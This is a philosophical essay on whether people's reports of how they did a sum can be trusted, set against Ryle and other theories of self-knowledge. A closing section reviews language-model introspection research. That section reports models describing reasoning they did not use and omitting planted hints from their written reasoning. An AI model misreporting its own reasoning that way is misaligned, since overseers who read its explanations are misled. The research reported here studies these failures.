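Researchers can interrupt people and watch what they do next, but a friend usually has only the person's word to go on. Suppose a pupil gets 408 for 17 × 24 and tells a friend, "I multiplied 17 by 20, then 17 by 4, and added the results." The friend might doubt that the report is sincere or, separately, that it is true. A pupil who copied 408 from a neighbour may say this to hide the copying. Another may say it in good faith after working out 17 × 25 and taking away 17. A report can also be insincere but true, if a pupil wrongly thinks they copied the answer and invents a method that happens to be the one they used.

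The report is also in the past tense, whereas most accounts of self-knowledge concern what people know while they are thinking. Even if the multiplier needs no source to say "I'm doing the fours", they need to remember the fours to say a minute later that they did them. This removes some of the protection philosophers find in first-person statements. Bar-On explains why people seldom challenge avowals, but "I multiplied 17 by 20" doesn't voice the speaker's present state. Anscombe's contrast between agents and onlookers also matters less. If the man who picked up the wrong tin of tea serves Darjeeling and says he made Irish Breakfast, he is wrong.

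### What the report rests on

Any account can allow for lapses of memory. The accounts differ on what the person had to remember, and therefore on what else could go wrong.

| Account | What the report rests on | How it could be false though sincere | How a second person could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhearing (Byrne) | Memory of silent words about 17, 20 and 4 | The words were a recitation, not a calculation | Compare the report with the words, if they could hear them |
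| Self-interpretation (Carruthers) | Memory of silent words, images and feelings, and an interpretation of them | The most plausible interpretation is wrong | Interpret the same evidence and look for alternatives |
| Inference from intention (Paul) | Awareness of intending to use this method, and the assumption that they did as they intended | They changed method partway without noticing | Find out how reliably they carry out such intentions |
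| Readiness (Ryle) and practical knowledge (Roessler) | The grasp of the task that guided each step, and memory of the steps | They did a step automatically, or have since lost track of how they did it | Interrupt them, change the numbers and question them |

On the source-based accounts, how far to trust the report depends on how much evidence the person had and how well they interpreted it. If the multiplier silently said "seventeen twenties, 340, four seventeens, 68, 408", they had good evidence, though someone going over a worked example might say the same words. If they said only "340" and "408", they had less. Someone who rarely talks to themselves might have had only a few images. If overhearing or self-interpretation is the right account, the friend should put less trust in such a person's report of their reasoning, even if the person is excellent at arithmetic. An ability-based theorist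 would expect the silent words to make little difference, except perhaps as an aid to memory.

If a device let the friend hear the multiplier's silent words, then on Byrne's account the friend would be nearly as well placed as the multiplier, as long as the friend knew whose words they were. Carruthers would add that the multiplier also had images and feelings, and knew what they had been doing beforehand. But if the friend had all of that too, the friend might do better, since on Carruthers's account people question their interpretations of others more readily than their interpretations of themselves. For example, the friend might wonder whether the multiplier was calculating or reciting, a question that might never occur to the multiplier.

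On an ability-based account, the device would still leave the friend knowing less than the multiplier. The multiplier remembered 340 as the result for the twenties and used it, while the friend heard only that "340" came before "68". Ryle held that a sleepwalker, a person in a panic or sometimes even a parrot could produce any single performance by accident or mechanically. Someone who had memorized the whole calculation without understanding why the addition comes last could produce the same transcript.

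The transcript would still be useful. If it contained "seventeen twenty-fives", the report would be doubtful on any of these accounts. But even if it matched the report perfectly, the friend would have to find out whether the person was in control of the steps, for example whether the person would have noticed a slip or gone on differently with different numbers.

### Tests of understanding

To tell whether someone really understands an argument they have heard, Ryle would want them to put it in their own words or in French, invent concrete examples, stand up to cross-questioning, draw further consequences and point out where it conflicts with other theories. He would judge his own understanding by the same tests, but he admits that he would probably apply them less thoroughly and be "more easily satisfied". If most people are like this, a friend has an advantage over them in testing their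 understanding, and that advantage doesn't depend on access to anyone's mind.

The friend could adapt these tests to the sum. A good paraphrase might be "There are twenty-four seventeens, so I did twenty of them and then the other four." For a new example, the friend could set 17 × 26 and see whether the multiplier keeps the 340 and changes only the second part. Cross-questioning could include a trap, such as "So you added 68 to 350?" Someone who had kept track of the sum should reject the 350. The friend could also ask why the two results need adding, but a poor answer to this is weaker evidence, since people can often do sums they can't justify.

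Ryle holds that no single performance settles whether someone understands something or can do it. Someone may feel that they have suddenly understood an argument, but they will withdraw that claim if they then find that they can't paraphrase or illustrate it. A limited number of tests can still be enough. One correct long division wouldn't quite satisfy Ryle that a boy could do them, but twenty would, provided they were varied and new to the boy, and a good teacher who watched his working would need fewer.

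Ryle separates skill from luck in the same way. To tell whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by skill, we can see how he shoots when the wind gets up and whether he gives his neighbour sensible advice. We put a drunk chess player's brilliant move down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he can't describe the threat to his king.

These are sensible tests of whether someone can do something, but "I multiplied 17 by 20" is a claim about what they did. A person could pass every test and still have got 408 by remembering it from yesterday. Ryle partly acknowledges this problem when he says that a shot is skilful only if the soldier has the skill and used it on that occasion. The soldier gave some sign of using it by checking his breathing before he fired. Someone doing a sum silently gives fewer signs, and Ryle remarks that an examiner can't award marks for work that a candidate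 keeps to himself.

So for an ability-based theorist, the tests show how far the person's control extends and which parts of the report they can get right. The tests work best during the sum, while the person still needs the 340. A minute later, the person might reject the 350 only because they can quickly work out 17 × 20 again. The person may also control the sum at one level of detail but not at another, so the friend might trust them about multiplying by 4 but not about how they got the 68.

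A source-based theorist can also value the tests, since people are more likely to use a method they have mastered. But someone who knows the usual method well may infer from a few half-remembered numbers that they used it, and sincerely report this when they used another. On Carruthers's account, expertise could therefore make some false reports more convincing to both speaker and listener.

### Checking a particular occasion

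Psychologists face this difficulty when they ask children how they did a sum. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, two trained judges sorted children's descriptions into five groups: remembering the answer, counting down one at a time, breaking the problem into smaller ones, subtracting the units before the tens, and guessing or using a mixture of methods. The judges agreed on 97 per cent of the problems. This shows that the descriptions were clear, but not that they were true, because two judges can also agree on how to classify a false description.

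Response times offer an independent check on a report of reasoning. *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders* gives response times for problems that children solved from memory or by a procedure. For multiplication, the median time was 1.8 seconds from memory and 8.0 seconds by a procedure. Three-quarters of the remembered answers came within 2.5 seconds, while three-quarters of the worked-out answers took more than 5.5. A child who answers in a second and claims to have gone through several steps is therefore probably mistaken or pretending. But the times overlapped, since the slowest remembered answer took 15 seconds and the fastest worked-out answer took 2.3. A time of eight seconds also doesn't show which procedure the child used.

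A wrong answer can be more revealing. If the multiplier gets 398, they may well have taken 17 × 4 to be 58 and added it to 340, which fits what they say they did. Someone who worked out 17 × 25 and took away 17 would be unlikely to get 398. Checks like these are available whichever account is right, but they need evidence beyond the report.

### Guarded talk and shamming

People also choose what to say about their reasoning, and Ryle thought that guarded talk takes more interpreting than unguarded talk. The multiplier's remark is unguarded if he mutters "That's the twenties done" during the sum, but a pupil's answer to an examiner is usually guarded, even if the pupil is honest.

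People often choose their words carefully when they explain their reasoning, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone. The multiplier may leave out a false start with 17 × 25, or put the steps in a neater order, because they think the listener wants to know why the answer is 408. Their explanation may justify the answer well but be a poor record of how they reached it. A friend who wants to know how they reached it should give more weight to what they muttered while working it out.

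Ryle discusses two kinds of people who mean to deceive, hypocrites, who fake motives, and charlatans, who fake abilities. An examiner can test a charlatan by asking him to do what he claims he can do. Motives are harder to test, because a conceited person who knows he is being tested may take care to seem modest. Another sum will expose the pupil who copied 408 if he can't multiply, but if he can and copied out of laziness, he will do the sum correctly and explain it well. The teacher would then need different evidence, such as an odd mistake that the pupil and his neighbour both made in the previous question.

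Any report might be a pretence, but Ryle calls the worry that they all are "an empty menace". A hypocrite who shams contrition behaves as contrite people do, so both he and the people he deceives must know what real contrition is like. Ryle adds that the hypocrite couldn't fool anyone unless people were usually right about who is contrite. This doesn't seem to follow, because forgers need genuine banknotes to copy, yet most of the notes in a particular drawer could still be forgeries. The argument better supports the claim that people must have learned from some genuine cases. For reports of reasoning, these probably include sums on paper, where a teacher can compare what a child says with what the child wrote.

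The argument also doesn't help with sincere mistakes. For Ryle, exposing a sham means discovering that someone is imitating people who aren't shamming. A person who confabulates isn't doing this, so there is no trick to detect. The split-brain patient who explained why he had pointed to the shovel would presumably have passed any test of honesty. Some cases fall in between, since Ryle allows that people can deceive themselves by acting a part. Evidence of the multiplier's honesty should therefore reassure the friend that the multiplier isn't lying, but it supports the truth of the report only as far as the multiplier knows their own reasoning.

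### Reports from language models

Researchers have begun to ask similar questions about language models, programs trained on human writing to produce text. That writing includes many descriptions of how people think, so a model's fluent description of its own working is poor evidence that the description is true. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked one of Google's models to write a short poem about elephants and describe its "creative process". The model said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't have done. They conclude that it was mimicking human reports.

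Comșa and Shanahan do count another case as a minimal form of introspection. They tested a model that had no direct access to its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. The model could sometimes infer whether the temperature was high or low from the style of a sentence it had just written. This is a clear source-based case, and a person who read the sentence could have made the same inference.

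*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a closer parallel to the multiplier, a Claude model adding 36 and 59. The researchers found that one internal path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when a user asks how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but had to learn separately how to do them internally. A model like this could pass many of Ryle's tests on schoolbook addition and still misreport how it added these two numbers. The finding counts against trusting a report just because the agent is competent. It counts less against an ability-based account, since nothing suggests that the model had to keep track of the two paths as steps in a task.

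Some experiments test for something more like an inner sense. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added patterns representing a concept, such as dust, to the internal activity of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. In the best conditions, the best model detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

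Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that two other models could often detect an injection without identifying the concept. When one of the models named the wrong concept, it chose "apple" about three-quarters of the time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models often reported an injected thought when, without any injection, they had been told in ordinary text to be obsessed with a concept. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual. Their criticism is of claims of an inner sense, and they accept that models could more easily meet the requirements of an inferential account like Carruthers's.

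In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model afterwards called it an accident. When they also planted a representation of bread in the model's activity before that point, it accepted the word as intended. The model's judgment looks more like Paul's inference from an intention than Roessler's practical knowledge, because it seems to draw on an earlier state that played no part in producing the word. The researchers could therefore make the model falsely report an intention by tampering with that state.

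The newest results suggest that an outsider can sometimes identify what happened inside a model better than the model can. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. In their main test, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 99.1 per cent for a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The comparison was uneven because only the classifier had learned from labelled examples, but the model clearly had no advantage over an observer who could read its activity. Other evidence favours the models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on privileged access as mixed. In one study it covers, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

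When a model writes out its steps, the later ones may depend on the earlier ones, as in a serial operation. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied written addition in one model at three successive stages of its later training. Blocking the model's access to what it had written about carrying changed its later predictions more at the last two stages than at the first. An ability-based theorist would look for this kind of dependence. But Dalton also gave the version from each stage steps that another version had written, and found that accuracy depended mainly on which version had written them. Other versions could use the steps about as well as the version that wrote them, so using the steps doesn't require having produced them.

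Written steps can also contribute to an answer but omit something else that influenced it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, when researchers planted hints about the answer, models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. Even an explanation that names the right influence may do so by luck. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model could pass behavioural tests of its explanations without drawing on the real cause to produce them. Similarly, a pupil might say that a classroom poster gave them the idea for their method and be right, but only be guessing from the fact that posters often give pupils ideas.
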